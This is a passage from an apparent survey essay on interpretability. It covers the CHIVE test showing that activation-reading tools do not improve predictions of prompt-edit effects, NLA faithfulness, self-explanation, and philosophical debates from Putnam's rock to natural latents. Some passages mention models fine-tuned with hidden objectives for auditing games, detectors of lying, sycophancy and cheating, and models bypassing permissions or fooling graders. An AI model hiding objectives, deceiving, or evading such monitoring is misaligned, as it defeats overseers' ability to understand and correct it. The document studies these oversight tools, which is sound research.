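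One investigator asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma wrongly treated max as the upper limit. When the investigator renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, Gemma made this error in only 1 of 30 answers.

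Other edits tested the explanation. The names "upper" and "lower" produced the error 57% of the time. Showing Gemma the function without the surrounding code left the error rate at 93%, so the rest of the program did not cause the error. Adding a comment that stated what the parameters actually did lowered the rate only to 73%.

Karvonen and colleagues don't assume that the investigator's written explanations are correct. They score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits.

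### Scoring the predictions

Each test item is a claim that an edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. For example, renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true. The test leaves out edits with effects between 15 and 50 points because, with 30 answers in each batch, the measured difference can have a standard error of up to 13 points. The false claims are plausible because each began as a hypothesis the investigator thought worth testing.

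The researchers also removed claims whose causes were vague, whose edits changed several things at once, or whose effects did not recur. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma (682 true and 612 false) and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model.

The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, receives the transcript and a claim and gives the probability that the claim is true. In some conditions it can also make up to five calls to one of these tools:

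- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about activations it receives as input.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes an English description of an activation, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second network can rebuild that activation.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at chosen points in the text, with a short description of each.

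The predictor can't change the prompt or the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result it has to predict.

### No improvement over the transcript

The main score is AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the scores for the claims about Gemma.

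| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool raised any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. With Opus, Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and the number of positions read at each call. The resulting scores differed from the transcript-only score by −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. A very small benefit is still possible, since an AUROC of 0.81 on this many claims has a standard error of about 0.012. Comparing predictions on the same claims, however, measures the difference more precisely than that standard error suggests.

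The result held for Qwen3-8B, with and without visible reasoning, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. For short transcripts, the researchers gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, so there was no need to choose where to look, but this did not help either. They also rewrote the prompts by hand and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, so they had little reason to want a negative result.

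The tools did affect the predictions. With the NLA, Opus reversed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so its overall accuracy fell from about 73.5% to 71.5%. AUROC changed less because it depends on how Opus ranks the claims, so a general shift towards "no effect" does not lower it.

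### How an accurate reading can fail to help

Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to search the NLA's descriptions for any statement that the edited part of the prompt had caused the behaviour. They found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Checking every token instead of only those the predictor had chosen raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the transcript.

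A tool can read every activation correctly and still fail to predict what a model will do. Suppose a prompt contains two hints, A and B, that the answer is "yes", and two networks both record which hints are present. One network answers "yes" if it finds either hint. The other answers "yes" only if it finds hint A.

| Prompt | Hints recorded by both networks | Network that uses either hint | Network that uses only hint A |
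|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A and B | Yes | Yes |
| Hint A removed | B | Yes | No |

On the original prompt, both networks record the same hints and give the same answer, so a perfect description of their activations would be identical. But removing hint A changes only one network's answer. The networks differ in their weights, which determine how each would respond to another input. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that predicting the effects of edits may similarly require access to a model's weights or circuits. They also acknowledge that the activations may contain the causal information and that current tools may fail to extract it.

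One of their earlier runs shows how a description can mislead. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The NLA's descriptions at that name referred to famous streamers. Xqc is a famous streamer, but Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The predictor put the probability that changing this default would matter at 0.56 without the NLA and 0.32 with it. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

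Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give more systematic evidence that reading a state and predicting an edit are different abilities. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the period of a book, the age of a blogger and the native language of an essay writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The NLA descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen did not report when asked directly.

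Bazzani and Mossing also used NLA descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and checked those judgments by removing the hint. They improved the NLA by letting it read several layers and earlier parts of the text, and by rewarding accurate claims. Most of their other scores rose substantially, but the score for hints did not. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, and that the NLA may already report that information.

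The CHIVE result is therefore good evidence that these tools, used in this way, do not help predict the effects of prompt edits. It is weak evidence about whether the structures they describe are in the network, because a true description would also fail to improve the predictions if it only repeated the transcript or omitted the cause.

### Auditing games

The same kinds of tool have helped in auditing games. In a typical game, researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and measure whether a tool helps an investigator find it. "Taboo" models, for example, keep a word secret. An investigator can often find the word by reading which concepts are active just before the model replies and looking for one that is absent from the conversation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026)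 had an NLA describe how each fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the Taboo models they tested.

This strategy doesn't work for ordinary behaviour, because the cause is usually something in the prompt, like the names max and min, and no out-of-place concept reveals it. Success in an auditing game is evidence that a tool can detect an implanted secret, but not that it can explain a natural mistake.

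Nobody knows the best achievable score on the CHIVE test, because some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without running them. The test's read-only rule also excludes steering and patching, which researchers often use to test causal claims. In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues say most of the behaviours they studied were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A model may have more distinct representations of sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader.

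Anthropic's safety reports use these tools mainly to support claims about what a model believed, such as that it knew its code was concealing misbehaviour. Such claims often imply a prediction about the effect of an edit. If a report says that a model bypassed its permissions because it considered this legitimate, readers will be reassured only if they infer that it would not have done so otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive evidence and, ideally, confirming them by experiment.

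Defenders of the tools often say the tools suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had supplied the explanation. They described each behaviour without its cause to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which were trained before the cases were published. Each model's first three guesses included the right cause in at least 60% of attempts. This test may be too easy, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

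### What rebuilding an activation can check

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a conceptual objection to how NLAs are trained. A verbaliser network describes an activation, and a reconstructor network turns the description back into an activation. The closer the result is to the original, the better the score. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without giving a true account of what the activation does.

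A description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the list of words to rebuild the activation. If someone replaced the rest of the description with a false account of the activation's purpose, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. A false account that barely changed it would score about as well as the original.

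Šekrst and Geld cite experiments by the NLA's developers and ran none themselves. Removing true claims from descriptions harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, which suggests that the score is somewhat sensitive to truth. But removing false claims on a related subject did more harm than removing unrelated false ones, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. We would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth. All the claims tested were about the input text, so there is no direct evidence on claims about the model's reasoning.

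*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a similar prediction on one released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The NLA's descriptions beat descriptions taken from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies with one claim changed to be false, they won only 60.2% of the time. With a sample of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The test also assumed that the original descriptions were true, so any errors in them could have lowered the score.

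Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using NLA descriptions as evidence:

- **Independence:** researchers should test a sample of the claims in a way that could refute them, for example by changing the activation and checking the model's behaviour.
- **Reference:** they should report the part of a description that identifies an activation separately from the part that says what it does.
- **Stakes:** they should demand stronger evidence when a mistake would cost more. They should also report how often checkable claims are false, and treat this as the minimum error rate for the claims they can't check.

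CHIVE nearly meets the independence condition, because an edit can contradict an explanation. However, it measures how useful a description is to a predictor, not whether the description is true.

Šekrst and Geld also suggest a less demanding check. A researcher would change a clause in the description, measure how this changes the rebuilt activation, and add that difference to the model's activations. The NLA's developers did this with a model that was planning a rhyme. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, the model ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. But Šekrst and Geld say that in a similar experiment, the model may have responded to the added content as it would to an instruction in the prompt. Their check has the same weakness, since the edit could change the output even if the original description was wrong about the activation's role.

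### Whether a self-explanation uses the real cause

A model's own explanations can also miss the cause. In one CHIVE investigation, Qwen3-8B had to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

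Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved, including on kinds of prompt absent from their training. On new investigations, they did about as well as Opus 4.8 did when reading the transcript. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, so the researchers found no evidence that Qwen was using private information about its own internal state.

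*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. It describes training Qwen3.6-27B, partly on data made with the CHIVE procedure, to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role. The observer detected lying, sycophancy and cheating with a mean AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an external model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two other models trained on the observer's data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper takes as evidence that an observer benefits from sharing weights with the model it observes. However, both scored well below the external model, which had no such training, so they may have learned the task badly.

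Eftekharizadeh (2026) asks in *What Would Falsify It?* what evidence would show that a model draws on the real cause of its answer when it explains that answer. The experiments added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations credited the cue in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. A model might still use the cue while producing an explanation that doesn't mention it.

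Eftekharizadeh argues that the usual kinds of internal evidence can't settle this without a control that removes the identity of the cue:

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Another possible reason | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect | They matter for producing any text | Other components of the same kind and general importance |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes it | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue |
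| A direction in the activations reveals the cue | The model records the cue but doesn't use it | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels |

For the last kind of evidence, the proposed standard has three requirements. The effect of changing the activations along the cue's direction must be distinguishable from zero. The control must reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. The control's effect must also be small compared with the effect of changing the cue itself. Eftekharizadeh fixed these rules before seeing the test data. A claim that fails them is only "not established", because the model might use the cue in a way the experiment did not test.

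None of the three main models met the standard. The most informative failure was in Llama-3.2-3B, where the fitted directions accounted for about 95% of the variation between cues. Erasing the cue's direction shifted the start of the explanation by 0.28% of the amount that changing the cue did. This was a larger effect than that of a random direction matched to the general spread of the activations. But the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the cue's direction failed the stricter comparison.

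The scrambled-label control may be too strict, however. It is fitted to the same differences between activations, and nearly all the variation in those differences comes from the cues, so the resulting direction probably still carries some information about the cue even when the labels are wrong.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard when Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue's component of the activations with the component for a different cue. But this changed the activations about three times as much as one control did and twelve times as much as the other, so the larger effect may be due to the size of the change. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and this imbalance without changing the standard. Replacing the cue also changed whether the cue agreed with the answer being explained, so we can't tell from this result whether the model was responding to the cue itself or to the disagreement.

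## Whether a successful predictive model shows that the structure is in the network

Even if a formal model correctly predicts every held-out result a researcher can think of, a sceptic can say that the structure is in the researcher's description and not in the network. Philosophers were having this argument about brains and computers in the 1980s, when Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton.

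### Putnam's rock

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that fixes which state follows which. A physical object implements the automaton if we can match the object's states to the automaton's so that the physical changes follow the rule. Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that almost any object meets this condition for any automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the construction, which has five steps:

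1. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B, and a period, such as 12:00 to 12:07.
2. Divide the period into seven one-minute intervals.
3. For each minute, group together all the exact physical states that the rock passes through, and call the groups *s*₁ to *s*₇. The groups don't overlap, because radiation from outside keeps changing the rock and it is never in exactly the same state twice.
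4. Define physical state *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and physical state *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆".
5. Match *a* to A and *b* to B.

The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, as the automaton requires. The method works for any automaton without inputs, because we define the groups after we know what the rock did. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have a mind. Putnam concluded that this theory of the mind must be wrong.

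Interpretability has the same problem if researchers may define a network's internal states however they like. The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps is a version of Putnam's result for neural networks.

### Transitions that never happened

Chalmers objects that Putnam's matching covers only what the rock actually did. If the rule takes A to B, the object must go to *b* whenever it is in *a*, however it got there. If a passing lorry had shaken the rock at 12:03, Putnam's construction would give us no reason to expect *b* next. Some critics object instead that *a* and *b* are unnatural states, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support the objection.

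The automaton's rule may also cover states that a particular run never visits, and a real implementation has to reproduce the whole rule. Suppose the rule takes one such state, C, to D. The object then needs a physical state that matches C, and if it were in that state, it would have to move to one that matches D. Putnam's construction matches nothing to C because it reproduces only one run.

Researchers can apply this standard to a neural network much more easily than to a rock, because they can rerun the network with any input or activation changed. Interchange interventions test transitions that didn't happen in the original run. Li and colleagues tested unvisited states when they edited Othello-GPT's activations to represent boards that no legal game can reach.

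Other philosophers have doubted that unused transitions can matter. Chalmers mentions that Tim Maudlin asked how blocking an idle connection could change a system's conscious experience. Bishop also replied to Chalmers, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, without defending Putnam's claim about every open system. Even if these doubts are right about consciousness, they don't help a sceptic about interpretability, because the claim that a network uses an algorithm is partly a claim about what the network would do if its internal values were different.

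### What the reply leaves open

Chalmers goes on to show that his requirement is easy to meet when the automaton has no inputs. The object needs a clock, which is a part that reliably passes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose the rule takes A to B, B to A, and C to A. We can match the combinations of clock and dial like this:

| Dial setting | First clock state | Second | Third | Fourth |
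|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B |
| 2 | C | A | B | A |

If the dial is at 1, the object never visits C. But if the dial had been at 2, the object would have started in C and then moved to A, as the rule requires. Every transition is reliable, including those that never happen. Most physical objects contain something that can serve as a clock and a dial.

Inputs make the condition harder to meet, because the object must respond correctly to each possible input. But Chalmers shows that an object with the right outputs implements the automaton if it also has a dial and records all its inputs. For example, suppose a program checks whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 either way. A device that always outputs 0 would implement this program if it also had a dial and an input record, even though it never checks whether a number is prime. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive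 but accepts it for automata of this kind.

Chalmers's solution is to require more structure. In a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of values, and the rule determines how each value depends on the others. He stipulates that each value has its own physical region. Very few objects have parts that interact in the way a complex automaton of this kind requires.

Requiring each value to have its own physical region would rule out most unrestricted alignment maps, but it would also exclude any value that a network spreads across shared neurons. The searches for XOR formulas had a similar restriction. Chalmers says there are alternatives to physical regions, and researchers need one for networks, such as allowing only linear maps.

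The requirement also does not make the answer unique. Shagrir argues that, under the available theories of implementation, one system can implement several different complex automata at once. The hand-built XOR network is a small example, because two formulas passed every interchange test on it. Chalmers's reply therefore defeats the claim that a network contains every algorithm, but it does not rule out that a network contains more than one.

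### Descriptions that save work

Another reply to Putnam, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, proposes that a match should count only if it is simple compared with the program. The essay points out that we could match the whole numbers to any program by letting the number *N* stand for step *N*. We would have to list the program's steps to write down that match, so the numbers would contribute nothing.

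Daniel Dennett had already made economy the test of whether a pattern exists. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, starts with pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white dots and so on, which produces five black bars, but random noise has changed some of the dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Anyone who notices the bars can send a short rule and a list of exceptions instead. The cost of the exceptions depends on the noise:

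| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits needed for the exceptions, with the best code |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 73 |
| 10% | About 422 |
| 25% | About 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50%, using the rule no longer shortens the description, so the bars are no longer a pattern in that picture, even though the same program drew them. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description. Such a description also lets people predict the next dot better than chance.

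Putnam's rock fails this test. To define *a* and *b*, we have to list the exact states the rock passed through, so the definitions are no shorter than that list. They also don't cover the rock's state at 12:08, so they predict nothing. Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition passes because it is far shorter than the list of output scores it approximates.

Dennett's second example is closer to a neural network, because we know its low-level workings completely. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is on or off, and one rule determines its next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The squares don't move, but certain groups of five lit squares, called gliders, reappear a little further along every few steps. A player who thinks in terms of gliders can often predict what will happen without calculating every square, although stray lit squares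 sometimes make the prediction wrong.

One could even, in principle, build a chess computer out of such parts, on a grid of about ten trillion squares. Someone who recognised it as a chess computer could predict its next move by looking for a good one. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the same way, as patterns that let us predict people's behaviour without tracing every nerve signal. On this view, a higher-level description of a network can still be true and useful when we know all of the network's arithmetic.

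Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, applies the same test to what networks learn about the world. He says a network has some understanding of a system if it contains a model that captures real patterns in the system and reliably supports predictions. He argues that many networks meet this standard but that their understanding is "fractured", or spread over many pieces that each work only locally. The local rules in Othello-GPT fit this description.

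### When two patterns pass

Several descriptions of the same data can save work. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on a simple rule and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated rule that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise, and both can get rich. If the data are 900 dots, and Jones is wrong about 10% of them and Brown about 5%, Brown needs about 164 fewer bits to list his exceptions. If his rule takes 164 bits more to write down, the two descriptions are equally short.

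Dennett accepts that the same thing can happen with beliefs. He imagines that Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and that only Brown predicts she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown does when he is wrong about what she will order for dinner. If the two men are right about equally often over the years, there may be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in her behaviour, with no deeper fact to settle which gives her actual beliefs. The choice between them then depends on what the observer needs.

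The test is therefore too weak to support claims about mechanism. For example, one network used the pizza algorithm, yet the clock formula fitted its scores fairly well. By Dennett's standard, the clock is a real pattern in those scores, but it describes an algorithm the network didn't use.

However, researchers could choose between the formulas in that case, because the pizza formula fitted better with almost no added complexity and also predicted where single circles would fail. Researchers can examine and intervene on the inside of a network, whereas Brown and Jones have only Ella's behaviour. Two descriptions that predict a network's outputs equally well may differ in how well they predict what happens inside it. The XOR formulas are a harder case because both remain consistent with the results of interventions.

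Mathematics can also limit the number of ties. *Brainchildren*, a Bactra Review piece on a book by Dennett, mentions a uniqueness proof in computational mechanics, the theory behind the predicted fractal for Mess3. The proof shows that a random process has essentially only one most compact set of states that loses no predictive power. The review doesn't say how this affects Dennett's argument. The proof doesn't refute him, because it covers only predictors that give up no accuracy, and Jones and Brown both give up some for convenience. The proof is also about the process that generates the data, and a network may store more than the most compact description of that process requires.

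### Discoveries, tools and design choices

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are the most confident realists about explanations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that the world has regularities, that training data reflect them, and that a network can generalise only by learning some of them. In their view, the resulting internal computation is already an explanation of the network's behaviour, which researchers have to extract. They call an idealised version of this explanation the ur-explanation and argue that there is only one. It may be uninteresting, for example if the network has memorised its answers or relies on a collection of crude rules.

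On this view, an explanation can be wrong even if it always gives the right output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's activations. For the hand-built XOR network, the account that includes both formulas is more faithful by this standard.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a "match", because an explanation in terms of "A OR B" has a single value where a real network has hundreds of activations. Somebody must choose a map between them, and freedom in that choice made the unrestricted searches trivial. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the whole project depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise.

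*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against assuming that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Similarly, sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide a network into coarser or finer features. The paper argues that these divisions may suit different purposes, whereas many researchers treat the variation as a sign that they haven't yet found the right features. It proposes judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

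This view is close to treating explanations as useful surrogates for the network. An explanation can still fail, because an intervention can show that a proposed part has no effect. But two researchers may divide the network differently and both be right, if one wants to detect deception and the other wants to understand how the network generalises. Realists can also accept several levels of description. The disagreement is over incompatible accounts at the same level that predict equally well. A realist must expect some further evidence to separate them.

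Williams and colleagues also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal pattern (such as a circle in the activations), from its content, which is what the pattern stands for (such as the months). A model that predicts the positions and effects of twelve points is good evidence about the vehicle. To tell whether the points stand for months, or only for the words that tend to appear in different seasons, we also need a theory of what gives a pattern its content.

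It is hard to tell which attitude is more common. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) classified three of five papers as treating learned structures as constructions and none as taking a realist view. But one person selected and classified all five, so this is very weak evidence about the field.

A third view is that justification comes from how scientists build and use a network. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, asks when a network represents something in the world well enough for scientists to draw conclusions about it. Traditional accounts require a relation such as similarity, which scientists establish by matching parts of a model to parts of its target. Kieval argues that people who use neural networks rarely do this, and instead train the network and read off its predictions.

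Deflationary accounts of representation require only that scientific practice justify the conclusions drawn from a model. Kieval thinks that these accounts could cover neural networks, but that the word "representation" becomes trivial if any successful prediction counts. He argues that design choices based on theory can supply the missing justification. For example, the protein-folding system AlphaFold2 has parts designed to make its estimated distances between amino acids obey the triangle inequality. If A is 3 units from B and B is 4 from C, then A can't be more than 7 from C. Constraints like this give scientists some reason to expect that the network has learned the structure of real proteins, even if they can't read its activations, and more reason than they would have with a general-purpose network that lacks such constraints.

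Kieval says that probes and patching don't show whether scientists can use a network to reason about the world, because they show only what information the network uses. That seems right for proteins, but it also limits how useful his account is for interpretability. A design constraint makes a network more likely to learn some structures, but it doesn't show which one the network learned. Othello-GPT had no built-in knowledge of the board, and the evidence that it represents the board came from probes and interventions.

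### When two predictors must share a variable

These positions would be easier to compare if making good predictions sometimes required a particular structure. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result of this kind. In its setup, Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model contains a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains why the observations are related. The two models assign the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂, but their latent variables may be completely different.

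The result depends on two conditions. A latent variable *M* satisfies **mediation** if the observations are independent once we know *M*:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *M*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *M*) × *P*(*X*₂ | *M*).

A latent variable *R* satisfies **redundancy** if we can work it out from either observation alone:

*R* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂), for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The main theorem is that any *M* that satisfies mediation determines every *R* that satisfies redundancy. In the exact case, the proof is short. The observations are independent given *M*, so for any value *r*, the probability that *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) both equal *r* is the product of their separate probabilities, *P*(*R* = *r* | *M*)². But the two functions always agree, so this probability is also *P*(*R* = *r* | *M*). Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so once we know *M*, we know whether *R* equals *r*.

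A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions. If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's contains all the information in Alice's, and perhaps more. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice can't get this guarantee in any other way. Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *X*₁. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must then be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her variable must be a function of *X*₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

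### A coin of unknown bias

Their worked example is a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. *X*₁ is a batch of 1,000 flips and *X*₂ is another 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because once we know it, one batch tells us nothing more about the other. The median of a batch, which is simply whichever side came up more often, almost satisfies redundancy. The two batches nearly always agree on it unless the coin is close to fair:

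| Chance of heads | Chance that both batches favour the same side |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.51 | About 60% |
| 0.53 | About 95% |
| 0.60 | Almost 100% |

Wentworth and Lorell measure uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. Seeing one batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A batch of 1,000 flips is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of a half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

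The approximate version of the theorem adds up the errors in the conditions. Mediation has no error and the redundancy error counts twice, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the errors more carefully reduces this to 0.058 bits.

The median does not determine the bias, because "mostly heads" could mean a bias of 60% or 90%. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be approximately a natural latent, since either batch gives a good estimate of it, but they don't calculate the error.

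Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. If each batch were a single flip, all four combinations of heads and tails would be possible, so the only exactly redundant variable would be a constant, which can't explain why the flips tend to match. An exact natural latent exists only if the observations always agree on some quantity and are independent once we know that quantity.

### From probabilistic models to activations

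*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes how the theorem might apply to a neural network. Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob uses a large network that makes the same predictions. If a researcher finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias. If she finds activations that she could estimate from either set of a hundred rolls alone, the bias must approximately determine them. Activations that meet both conditions are equivalent to the bias, apart from small errors.

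The theorem makes a strong assumption, that Alice and Bob agree exactly on how likely each combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂ is. They must also divide the data into these two parts in the same way, though they may disagree about the rest of the world. The stated error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for differences in predictions. A language model and a person rarely agree so closely about anything as complicated as ordinary text.

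The theorem is also about variables in probabilistic models, whereas a network's activations are numbers it calculates from its input, so someone has to show that particular activations serve as *M*. Suppose a network reads the first 1,000 flips of a coin and forecasts the next 1,000. A set of activations satisfies mediation, under the network's own forecasts, if everything that affects the forecast passes through it. A researcher could test this by changing the first batch while holding those activations fixed, which should leave the forecast unchanged. A transformer often fails this test when the researcher picks activations from only one position, because later positions can also read information from earlier ones.

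Even if the activations pass, the theorem guarantees only that some function of them gives the median, and this function may be extremely complicated. A network that stored all 1,000 flips and did its calculations later would satisfy mediation perfectly, just as Bob does when he uses *X*₁ as his latent variable. So the theorem doesn't imply that the network has a direction for the coin's bias or that a linear probe could find one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited capacity will tend to represent the natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. This is plausible, but they offer it only as an intuition.

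Researchers can use the redundancy condition to check whether the network stores every flip or only an estimate of the coin's bias. If it stores every flip, two batches from the same coin will produce very different activations. If it stores only the estimate, the activations that carry the forecast should be nearly the same for both batches. Researchers can test this on coins they did not use to choose those activations. Everyday concepts such as cars and trees will need more than this test. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the conditions as a low-level tool and predicts that such concepts will involve several latent variables, each natural with respect to different observations.
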